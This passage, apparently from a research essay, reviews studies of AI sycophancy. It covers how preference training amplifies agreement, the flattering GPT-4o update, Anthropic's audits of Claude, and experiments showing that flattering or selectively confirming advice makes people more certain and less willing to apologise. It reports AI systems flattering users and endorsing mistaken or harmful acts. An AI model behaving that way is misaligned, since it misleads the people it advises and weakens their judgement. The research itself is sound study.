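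People also rated the AI that agreed with them as more persuasive, even though they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. If people can't tell which adviser influenced them, they can't be relied on to go back to the one they learned most from. However, the experiment probably exaggerates how much more the disagreeing AI changed their minds. People who give an extreme answer to a question often give a milder one when asked again, even if nothing has changed their minds. Here, a milder answer would count as moving towards an AI that disagreed and away from one that agreed, and the experiment couldn't measure the size of this effect because every group had a conversation. This tendency can't explain the average move of about 0.2 points on a five-point scale towards the AI's side, since the AI was equally likely to take either side.

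### Approval of balanced answers

People may like agreement and still be happy with an adviser that doesn't give it. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, showed 7,434 Americans AI answers to questions on 20 divisive issues, including abortion, gun control and deportation. Some answers argued for one side. Others gave a short paragraph to each side and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. People said how far they approved of each answer, and the researchers converted this to a scale from 0 for strong disapproval to 1 for strong approval:

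| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

People on both sides approved of the balanced answer almost as much as they approved of one that took their own side. When Stray and colleagues asked whether the answer was fair, the balanced one did even better, losing no more than about 2% on average. Balanced answers did worse on some issues. One on abortion lost 26% of conservatives' approval, and one on moving money from the police to social services lost 14% of liberals'. Even a neutral adviser challenges someone like the participant who complained that school vouchers are simply wrong and have no other side to present.

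Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reached a similar conclusion by having people compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people saw the answers as less slanted, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. In an article from Stanford's business school, Hall considers offering different AIs for different political views instead. People might feel less coerced if they could choose, and no company would be dictating values to everyone. But he wonders whether an AI that only tells people what they already believe is good for them.

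These studies are good evidence that people of both parties accept neutral answers, but weaker evidence that they would choose them. Stray and colleagues showed people only one answer per issue, to a question that somebody else had posted online. Small differences in approval matter much more when people can easily switch. If everyone gave a one-sided answer an approval score of 0.75 and a balanced one 0.69, the difference would look trivial, but everyone offered both would pick the one-sided answer.

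A balanced answer describes the opposing view without saying that the reader is wrong, so it doesn't challenge the reader either. The nearest thing to a challenging adviser in this experiment was the answer that argued only for the other side. It scored just below the midpoint of the scale. Ratings fell from approval to mild disapproval, a much larger drop than the one between the agreeing answer and the balanced one. An answer that took the reader's view seriously before criticising it might do better, but Stray and colleagues didn't test one.

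### The choice that no experiment has offered

None of these experiments let people choose a long-term adviser that questions their basic values. People who were given a choice made it after a few minutes, usually for just one more conversation or task. In the experiments where people used an adviser for weeks, the researchers had assigned it.

The AIs in these experiments also mostly challenged, or could have challenged, people's beliefs about how to achieve what they value, rather than the values themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues' challenging adviser only had to find faults in people's reasoning, and the headlines that He and colleagues used are true or false regardless of anyone's values. Even an AI that argues for taxing the rich may only be telling opponents that the tax would do less damage than they think.

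A better test would offer people several advisers for real decisions over many months and let them switch whenever they liked. One adviser would criticise their plans, and another would also question their aims. Researchers could see who tried each adviser, who stayed, and whether people were glad of the advice a year later. The later follow-up matters because agreement is pleasant immediately, while a challenge may only prove useful once the person has lived with the decision. For example, the widow could find the challenging adviser tiresome after three turns but be grateful later, when her children are still on speaking terms.

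Only 20% to 25% of people picked the challenging adviser for a personal problem, and it's hard to guess from this how many would pick one that challenged their values. People might be less willing to hear that their aims are wrong than that their reasoning is flawed. Or they might find a question about values interesting, because it doesn't accuse them of a mistake.

Most of the experiments that offered a choice made people settle on a single adviser, but real users can consult several. Someone could talk to a confirming chatbot every evening and consult a challenging one only before major decisions, such as changing jobs or signing a will. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, that person would have counted among the 54.6% who chose agreement.

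## How user approval and competition shape what AI companies offer

Outside an experiment, people can only choose among the advisers that companies offer. Companies train those advisers partly on what users and paid raters like, so a preference for agreement can make the advisers more likely to agree with users before anyone chooses one. The widow might welcome an adviser that challenges her but never come across one.

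### How ratings become behaviour

An AI company starts with a model that has learned to predict text, and teaches it to answer questions by showing it examples of good answers. The company then uses *preference training*, which trains the model on people's judgements of which of its answers is better. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the model writes four to nine answers to each prompt and raters rank them from best to worst. Even a ranking of four answers provides six pairwise comparisons.

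The company then trains a second model, the *reward model*, to give every answer a score, *r*. It sets the scores so that they predict the raters' choices as well as possible, using this formula for any two answers *a* and *b*:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = sigmoid(*r*_a − *r*_b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_a − *r*_b)))

The sigmoid function turns any gap in scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning.

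Finally, the company adjusts the original model so that its answers earn higher scores. The reward model is only a rough copy of human judgement, and a model that chases its scores too hard will find strange answers that score well by accident. So the company also penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour:

maximise: average reward − β × drift from the original model

The usual measure of drift is zero when both models give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities move apart. A small β lets the model change a lot. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain, this problem has an exact solution:

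new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose that 55% of raters prefer an answer supporting the widow's equal halves to one that raises her daughter's lost pay. The reward gap is then ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. If the original model gave each answer half the time and β is 0.1, then

odds of agreeing = 1 × e^(0.2 / 0.1) ≈ 7.4

which means that the model now agrees with her about 88% of the time. A slight majority among raters has produced an adviser that agrees almost nine times in ten. This happens because training pushes the model to give the higher-scoring answer as often as the penalty allows. It doesn't push the model to match the split among raters, which would require a β of 1.

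The same arithmetic would amplify a preference for criticism. If 55% of raters preferred the challenging answer, the model would agree only 12% of the time. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If 55% of raters instead preferred agreement, a model that originally agreed 1% of the time would end up agreeing about 7% of the time. Training therefore does little damage where the model was already confident that the user was wrong. This protects answers about simple facts more than answers to moral questions, on which a model has more reason to be uncertain.

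### How much raters reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that raters favour agreement. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, although they also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, so the 55% in the example is realistic.

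The same researchers tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an early version of Anthropic's assistant, on 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the endorsement, though on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Training may therefore be much more likely to produce an adviser that explains its challenges than one that only objects.

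As training went on, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Shapira and colleagues found a likely reason. They took factual questions on which a user pushes a wrong answer, produced 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept only the top-scoring one. As they increased the number of replies to choose from, the selected replies became more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest.

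More recent work suggests that raters like agreement less than the early results implied, and often for good reason. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, examined three sets of ratings. They calculated how often the preferred answer was the more validating one, minus how often it was the less validating one:

| Who gave the ratings | All claims | Contested moral or personal claims | Mistaken moral or personal claims |
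|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Real users of a site that compares AIs | +8.6 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| People in five countries, for research on diverse values | +1.5 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

The figures are in percentage points. In all three sets, the two answers were most often equally validating. Raters also favoured validating answers when the user's claim was correct, which is when an adviser should agree. But the moral columns are the most relevant to advice about values, and there the real users strongly favoured answers that agreed with them, even when the researchers judged their claims mistaken. The comparison doesn't adjust for other qualities, so some of those answers may have won because they were clearer or more useful.

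Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, because they hold whatever mistaken belief the question contains. If so, a company that wants its AI to give candid moral advice shouldn't rely on ratings from the people it advises. For example, a widow who asks about her will would be poorly placed to judge an answer that says it is unfair.

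They also propose to remedy this by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. To do so, a company must know which beliefs are false. It can look up which country grows the most rice, but not whether the widow's children should come before strangers. Penalising every agreement with a moral view would train the model to contradict people who were right.

Companies can also use AI raters that follow written criteria, but those criteria can favour agreement too. Without mentioning sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked one of Anthropic's models to write criteria for qualities such as supportiveness. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that validate the user's views and penalised answers that challenge them. The researchers then trained a small model on the criteria for each of 20 qualities. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the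 time when the criteria favoured the quality and 36.9% when they favoured its opposite. The effect was small, even though the researchers had picked qualities likely to produce it. Qualities picked at random had effects in both directions.

### The flattering update and the protests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

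Before OpenAI released the update, a small number of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. People may enjoy extravagant praise at first but tire of it over repeated conversations. The episode also fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that making chatbots more flattering than they ordinarily are does not increase demand for them.

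OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many people protested, and some described losing a friend. The company restored the model for paying subscribers within days. Users protested again when OpenAI retired it for good in February 2026, although OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

These users weren't asking for the April update back, since OpenAI had withdrawn it months earlier. They may have missed a familiar manner or a good writing partner as much as being agreed with. But even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is hundreds of thousands of people, and their reaction showed that a company can face a backlash for replacing an adviser its customers find warm.

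After the April episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases that show it, even when users like the new version. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help a challenging adviser whose value users see only later. Its plan to let people choose among several personalities could work against these changes, because anyone who finds the default too critical can switch to a gentler one.

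### What Claude's users approve of

Anthropic has compared users' approval with the risks in real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could disempower users by leading them to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that don't fit their values. Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. However, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind.

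The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Potentially disempowering conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whichever kind of risk they involved. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had adopted value judgements that weren't their own or had acted on Claude's scripts, for example by sending a former partner a message it had drafted. Ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they still believed it.

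Ratings fell partly because the AI classifier often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, and someone who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. But the pattern shows why a company can learn the wrong lesson from approval. If the widow rates the conversation tonight, she can't take into account the quarrel her children have after the funeral.

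Not all of these users were approving of flattery, either. The researchers counted a conversation as risky for value judgements if the user handed moral decisions over to Claude, whether or not it took the user's side. Some people evidently liked getting a firm verdict, which a challenging adviser could also give them. Under the same scheme, the safest AI is a neutral adviser that helps people clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing any. An AI that told the widow she was wrong to put her children first might count as risky.

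The study also tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not much change how common such replies were. So the reward model didn't simply copy users' ratings, but it gave little protection against disempowering replies.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that an AI grader had judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Claude might, for instance, agree that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. It was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. So users who dislike being challenged can sometimes stop it by objecting, without switching to another AI.

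Anthropic then tried to train Claude to stop doing this. It invented relationship conversations in which users pushed back in the ways that had worked before, and had Claude write two replies to each. Another copy of Claude graded the replies against Claude's *constitution*, the document that sets out how the company wants it to behave. User approval was not a factor in this step.

After new training, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it improved on other topics too. The test was hard because the new model had to continue real conversations in which an older model had already given in to the user. Anthropic changed many other things between the two versions, so it doesn't claim that the training caused the improvement.

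Anthropic concentrated on relationships because that topic produced the most sycophantic conversations. Spirituality may be closer to people's basic values, and conversations about it were sycophantic more often, but there were far fewer of them. A company that works on its most common problems first will tend to get to advice about ultimate aims late.

### What a company gains by agreeing

Companies can decide how much weight to give approval, and two economic models of newspapers suggest what they might choose. In *The Market for News* (2005), Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer assume that readers dislike being contradicted but also dislike slant. Let *d* be what the evidence supports, *b* what the customer believes, and *s* the slant that the source adds, so that the customer hears *d* + *s*. The customer's displeasure is

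χ*s*² + φ(*d* + *s* − *b*)²

where χ (chi) measures dislike of slant and φ (phi) measures dislike of disagreement. To find the slant that displeases the customer least, set the derivative with respect to *s* to zero:

2χ*s* + 2φ(*d* + *s* − *b*) = 0

*s* = φ(*b* − *d*) / (χ + φ)

Suppose the widow believes her daughter should get 50% of the money, but an honest assessment of the lost pay and pension, by her own idea of fairness, supports 70%. If she dislikes slant and disagreement equally, the best slant is −10 points, and the adviser tells her 60%. If she dislikes disagreement three times as much as slant, the best slant is −15 points, and she hears 55%. As long as she minds both, a company does best with an adviser that moves part of the way towards her view, as most ordinary chatbots roughly seem to do.

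A user can object to slant only if she has some way to suspect it, and on basic values she has no track record to go by. For these questions χ may be close to zero, in which case the formula gives *s* ≈ *b* − *d* and the adviser repeats her own view to her.

Competition doesn't stop firms from slanting reports towards customers' beliefs. If all customers hold the same belief, rival firms cut their prices but keep the same slant, because that is what customers want. If customers' beliefs differ, competition can sort them into separate audiences. Suppose that people in the widow's position hold beliefs spread evenly between 40% and 60%, and dislike slant and disagreement equally. A single firm serving everyone tailors its report to the middle belief, 50%, and reports 60%. In the model, two firms move apart to reduce price competition. They tailor their reports to beliefs 1.5 times as far from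 the middle as those of the most extreme customers. Here those beliefs are 35% and 65%, and the firms report 52.5% and 67.5%. Customers whose belief is below 50% choose the first firm, and the rest choose the second. Someone who believes 55% is closer to the first firm's report but still prefers the second, because it slants much less.

AI companies differ from these newspapers in two ways. Most people use chatbots for free, and firms that don't compete on price have less reason to offer different slants. An AI can also give each user a different slant, which a newspaper can't, so one company could please every audience at once. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models can adapt to users this way even without new training. When the researchers put a short profile of an invented user before that user's question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across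 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A memory feature that people like for its convenience could therefore make an adviser more likely to confirm their views.

In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro show that media firms may slant their reports even when customers want only the truth. If customers take agreement with their beliefs as a sign of competence, firms that want to look competent will slant their reports towards those beliefs.

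The widow who was 80% sure of her view, and thought her untested adviser as likely to be right 90% of the time as only half the time, can show how this works. Suppose the adviser is in fact the good kind, starts from her 80% and finds that the evidence goes against her. It should then think there is a 69% chance that she is wrong. If she assumes that it always reports honestly, her trust in it will end up, on average, at these levels:

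| What the adviser tells her | If the truth never comes out | If the truth comes out |
|---|---|---|
| She is right | 60% | 31% |
| She is wrong | 34% | 50% |

The adviser earns more trust by agreeing if nobody learns the answer. But with these numbers, honest disagreement earns more trust when the truth has at least a 58% chance of coming out. A tax question is likely to meet that threshold, but a question of basic values is not. Gentzkow and Shapiro also find that competition can reduce slant, because a rival may expose a firm's mistakes. A rival AI could expose a mistake about the widow's pension far more easily than one about her values.

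### When each audience trains its own AI

Companies can end up with different audiences without planning to. Törnberg and colleagues describe a possible "centrifugal alignment spiral". People with different politics choose different AIs, each AI learns from its own users' feedback, and the AIs grow further apart, which gives people more reason to choose the one closest to their own politics.

To test the middle step, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on feedback from artificial users, whose preferences came from American opinion surveys. One copy's users were 90% Democrats, and the other's were 90% Republicans. They used preference training directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, and set β at 0.1. They then asked both copies 160 new questions that divide the parties.

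The two copies of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers to 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In all five runs for each model, the average difference was in the direction of the feedback. Qwen's copies diverged even on subjects left out of their training. With gentler training, Qwen's and Mistral's copies disagreed on only 3–4% of the questions.

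The 90–10 split is much stronger than the sorting seen so far. In the experiment with 1,884 Americans, the parties differed by at most about 20 percentage points in how often they chose a given AI. If two AIs were equally popular, a gap of that size would give each an audience split of about 60 to 40. The researchers chose the stronger split to make any effect easy to see.

They then simulated the whole spiral with 5,000 users and four AIs that started out almost alike. In each round, users tended to choose the AI closest to their politics. Each AI then moved towards its users' average position, at a rate η (eta), and was pulled back towards a neutral point, at a rate λ (lambda). If its audience stops changing, the AI settles at

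position = η / (η + λ) × average position of its users

In the main simulation, the pull towards the audience (η) was 0.05 and the pull towards neutral (λ) was 0.01, so an AI would settle five-sixths of the way from neutral to its audience's position. If λ were raised to 0.05, it would settle halfway. The formula has the same structure as Mullainathan and Shleifer's, with the pull towards neutral in place of dislike of slant, but in this model the result can occur without any company intending it.

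Small initial differences between the AIs grew, and AIs that began slightly to one side usually stayed on that side. The divergence largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the feedback so that each AI no longer learned from its own users. It also depended on how much users cared about political fit, which the main simulation set near the top of the plausible range. With less sensitive users or a stronger pull towards neutral, the AIs didn't always move apart. Nobody has yet tested whether real users would notice the differences this training creates and choose an AI based on them.

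Pooling the feedback is the simplest way to stop the spiral. In a separate test on a very small model, the two copies gave different answers to 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own audience. This fell to 16.9% when half the feedback came from the whole population, and to 3.8% when all of it did. The researchers ran each version only once, but the decline was steady. Rival companies would have to share their data to get the same effect across the market, and they have reasons not to.

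Pooling feedback also doesn't make an AI more likely to challenge users' values. It replaces the views of one audience with those of the average user, and Törnberg and colleagues point out that somebody still has to decide whose preferences count. Nearly everyone agrees with the widow that her own children come first, so pooled feedback would probably train an AI not to question that belief. Feedback from an unusual minority might at least produce one AI that does.

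### What pushes companies the other way

Programmers, lawyers and accountants pay for AI because they need correct answers, and they often notice when an answer is wrong. This gives companies a strong reason to offer candid assistants, at least for work. Anthropic reports that software development comes up in about 40% of Claude conversations, far more than relationships do. A model that learns to tell programmers about their bugs might also become more candid about subjects such as wills, just as Claude's improvement on relationships extended to other topics. But professionals mostly want AI to challenge how they pursue their goals, rather than the goals themselves. A company could also reserve a blunt assistant for professionals and sell a warm one to everyone else.

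Reputation can curb flattery quickly when the flattery is obvious, as it did in April 2025. It works less well against mild agreement in private conversations, because each user sees only their own. Still, Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear rise in sycophancy across the 54 models they tested, so competition doesn't seem to have pushed companies to make their models more and more flattering.

Courts and regulators may penalize companies for the worst cases of sycophancy. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the April update discusses where AI sycophancy may need more oversight. But a lawsuit requires serious harm that a court can trace to the AI, and nobody is likely to sue because a chatbot didn't challenge a mistaken value. A company might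 even consider it safer to offer an adviser that never questions values, since a disinherited son could blame an AI that persuaded his mother to change her will.

The remaining factor is company policy, which varies enough to suggest that the market allows more than one way to treat users. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from six developers, in which the user revealed a randomly chosen political identity before asking for the AI's view. All six systems went along with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which shows that they could all adapt their answers to the user. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT mirrored every user, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Anthropic's Claude refused to answer nearly everyone except strong conservatives, whom it answered 35% of the time without taking their side. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, accommodated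 only conservatives. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position whatever the user's politics.

Companies do build AIs that contradict their customers, but mostly on questions where the science or the moral verdict is settled. On a contested question such as abortion, AIs that didn't agree with the user usually refused to answer or gave a centrist answer, and neither response challenges the user's values. Policies can also change without notice. An earlier version of Grok accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while a later version accommodated only conservatives.

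## What AI advice does to people's moral and political judgement

When people ask an AI about something they have done, it approves more often than other people would. Cheng and colleagues measured the difference in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They counted how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, using 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 accounts of quarrels and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

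Their headline result is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That wording understates the gap, because the detailed results are differences in percentage points. On the advice requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87% of the time, an average difference of 48 points. The Decoder also reads the results as percentage points, with the 11 models ranging from 38 to 55 points above the human rate. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

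These rates exclude replies that took no clear position, and the typical model took a clear position on only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. So if the widow asks about leaving each child half, an ordinary AI may well avoid judging her plan, but if it does take a position, it will very likely side with her.

### Reddit votes as a moral standard

The accounts of quarrels came from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on whether the writer was at fault. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which voters had found the writer at fault. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

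The human rate for these posts is 0% only because the researchers chose posts where people hadn't cleared the writer. A model that decided by tossing a coin would clear half of these writers, so 51% doesn't by itself show a bias towards the user. A better test is whether a model clears both parties to the same quarrel, as in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. The result may also depend on the wording, since *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can change their verdict on the same conflict when the story is told differently or the question takes another form.

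The forum's voters hear only one side, but it is the writer's, so a vote against the writer is hard to dismiss. The voters may also have unusual norms, although Cheng and colleagues report that their findings held when they used paid crowdworkers' judgements instead.

A more basic problem is that a vote measures whether someone has broken the norms of the people voting. In much of the American South in 1850, a vote would have gone against anyone who sheltered a person escaping slavery. The Reddit test can therefore show that AIs excuse behaviour most people condemn, but not how well they advise someone whose whole society is mistaken, because in that case a good challenging adviser would have to contradict the vote.

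### After one conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then tested how this approval affects people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four quarrels where the forum had judged them wrong, and read a single reply. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o for eight turns. Some got an AI that endorsed their actions, and the others got one that disapproved. Everyone rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends, on seven-point scales. The table gives the average rating with the endorsing AI minus the average with the disapproving one.

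| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of people who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. A warm style made no significant difference to either rating. People trusted the same reply less when they believed it came from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much.

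People rated the quality of the endorsing replies 9–15% higher and were more inclined to use that adviser again. Many called the endorsing AI objective, fair or honest. In the experiment that varied the supposed source, people who saw their adviser as more objective were more influenced by its approval.

These experiments had no neutral adviser, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The differences in the table therefore combine any harm from approval with any effect of disapproval. In the live conversations, the published percentages imply that people rated themselves at about 5.2 out of 7 after approval and about 4.2 after disapproval, where 4 is the midpoint. How they would have rated themselves without a conversation is unknown.

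No one knows who was at fault in the real conflicts. Some people had probably behaved well, and an AI that criticised them anyway would have misled them. So the experiment with real conflicts shows that people's view of their own conduct depends a good deal on which adviser they get, but not that criticism makes that view more accurate. It is still encouraging that people who were criticised ended up more willing to apologise than people who were praised, even though they hadn't asked for criticism.

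The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. An AI could mislead the widow without saying anything false, by praising her fairness and never mentioning her daughter.

### Warning people about flattery

If people mistake flattery for objectivity, it might help to tell them that an AI may be flattering them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people, who each talked about a real conflict with an AI that took their side. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second said that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The third gave the same warning and added that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

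The two warnings about agreement made people trust the AI slightly less and reduced their interest in using it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the warnings did not clearly change how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. The results can't rule out a small benefit, a fall of up to 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt.

The labels didn't make people feel any less understood, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through this feeling of being understood rather than through people's opinion of the AI. This is a problem for anyone who uses a confirming adviser and plans to allow for its bias. The widow may know that her chatbot flatters her and still become more certain that an equal split is fair.

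### Conversations about politics

Flattery from AI also changes political opinions, though only slightly. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people in all. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary model, a second with a version that validated their view, and a third with a version that questioned it. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

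*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made people's views more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and increased their certainty by 4.04. The questioning chatbot made views less extreme by 2.28 points compared with the control group and also reduced certainty. The ordinary model didn't make views significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

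People saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased. The questioning chatbot was instructed to argue against them, but the validating one was also instructed to take a side, which people didn't notice because it was their own. If users judge bias this way, a challenging adviser will look partisan even when its criticism is fair, and someone who wants an unbiased adviser may choose one that flatters them.

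In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated validation from information. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or opposed the user's view, while others agreed or disagreed without giving facts. The validating chatbot left people with more extreme views than the questioning one only when the chatbots supplied facts. But people's enjoyment came mainly from validation. So it might be possible to make a challenging adviser more pleasant without giving up the information that makes it useful.

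A less extreme view isn't necessarily better, because some extreme views are correct, and a person who holds one for good reasons should keep it. The experiments do show that one-sided facts can move people in either direction, even when they aren't being careless.

### How selected evidence misleads a careful reasoner

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that flattery can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. The paper models the user as a *Bayesian*, someone who revises her beliefs exactly as much as the evidence warrants. She tells an AI her hypothesis and asks for more evidence. The AI gives her the sort of evidence she would expect to see if her hypothesis were true, and she assumes it is a fair sample.

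Suppose the widow wants to know whether families stay on good terms after an equal will when one child gave years of care. Under a hopeful theory, 80% of these families do, and under a gloomy theory, only 40% do. The gloomy theory is true, but she thinks the hopeful one is 60% likely, so her odds on it are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.

She asks an AI for examples of real families. Each family that stayed on good terms doubles her odds on the hopeful theory, because 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. Each family that fell out cuts the odds to a third, because 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3. An adviser that picks ten families at random will show her about four that stayed on good terms and six that fell out:

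odds = 1.5 × 2⁴ × (1/3)⁶ ≈ 0.03

Her belief in the hopeful theory drops from 60% to about 3%. A confirming adviser instead picks families to match what she told it, so it shows her about eight that stayed on good terms and two that fell out:

odds = 1.5 × 2⁸ × (1/3)² ≈ 43

She is now about 98% sure of a false theory. Every family was real, and her only mistake was assuming the AI hadn't selected them to suit her.

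Batista and Griffiths prove that, across many such users, the average belief doesn't change. For example, 100 widows might start with the same evidence, with 60 telling the AI the hopeful theory and 40 the gloomy one. After enough examples, each widow would be almost certain of the theory she told the AI. The average belief in the hopeful theory would still be 60%, whichever theory was true. If the examples had been randomly chosen families, nearly all 100 would have reached the right answer.

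United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes another model in which an ideal Bayesian is misled. In this model, each time the AI agrees with an idea, its agreement leads the user to propose a bolder version, which the AI also endorses.

The widow could not learn from any sample of families whether her children should come before strangers. But the AI can mislead her about values in much the same way, by selecting arguments instead of examples. If she believes it has given her the best points on both sides, but it has left out the strongest objections, she will reasonably conclude that there are no strong objections. She could protect herself by assuming that the AI always picks what suits her, but then she would learn nothing from it even when it was right.

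### A guessing game with GPT-5.1

Batista and Griffiths tested their idea on 557 people with an old puzzle about number sequences. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Most people first guess a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and then the AI showed them another sequence.

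| How the AI chose its sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As ordinary GPT-5.1 would | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used ordinary GPT-5.1. Their confidence also fell sharply, which was appropriate because most of them had learned that their guess was wrong but had not found the rule. A fifth version was instructed to praise people's thinking but was given no instructions about which sequences to show, and 11.8% of the people who used it found the rule.

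The evidence is stronger for confidence than for discovery. The difference in discovery between sequences that fitted people's guesses and sequences that contradicted them could easily be due to chance. Of the people who saw random sequences, 16% dropped out without giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed. This may have distorted the comparison a little, and may also be a sign that people dislike having their guesses challenged.

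The random sequences also led about twice as many people to the rule as the contradicting ones did, though Batista and Griffiths hadn't planned this comparison. A contradicting sequence such as 2, 8, 14 rules out "goes up by two" but still fits "goes up by equal steps", whereas a random one such as 40, 6, 22 rules out both. If the same holds for advice, an adviser that looks only for faults in the user's view may teach less than a neutral one that gives a fair sample of the evidence. But the game had a right answer and nothing was at stake, so it is weak evidence of how people would respond when an AI questions their values.

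### Teaching people different morals

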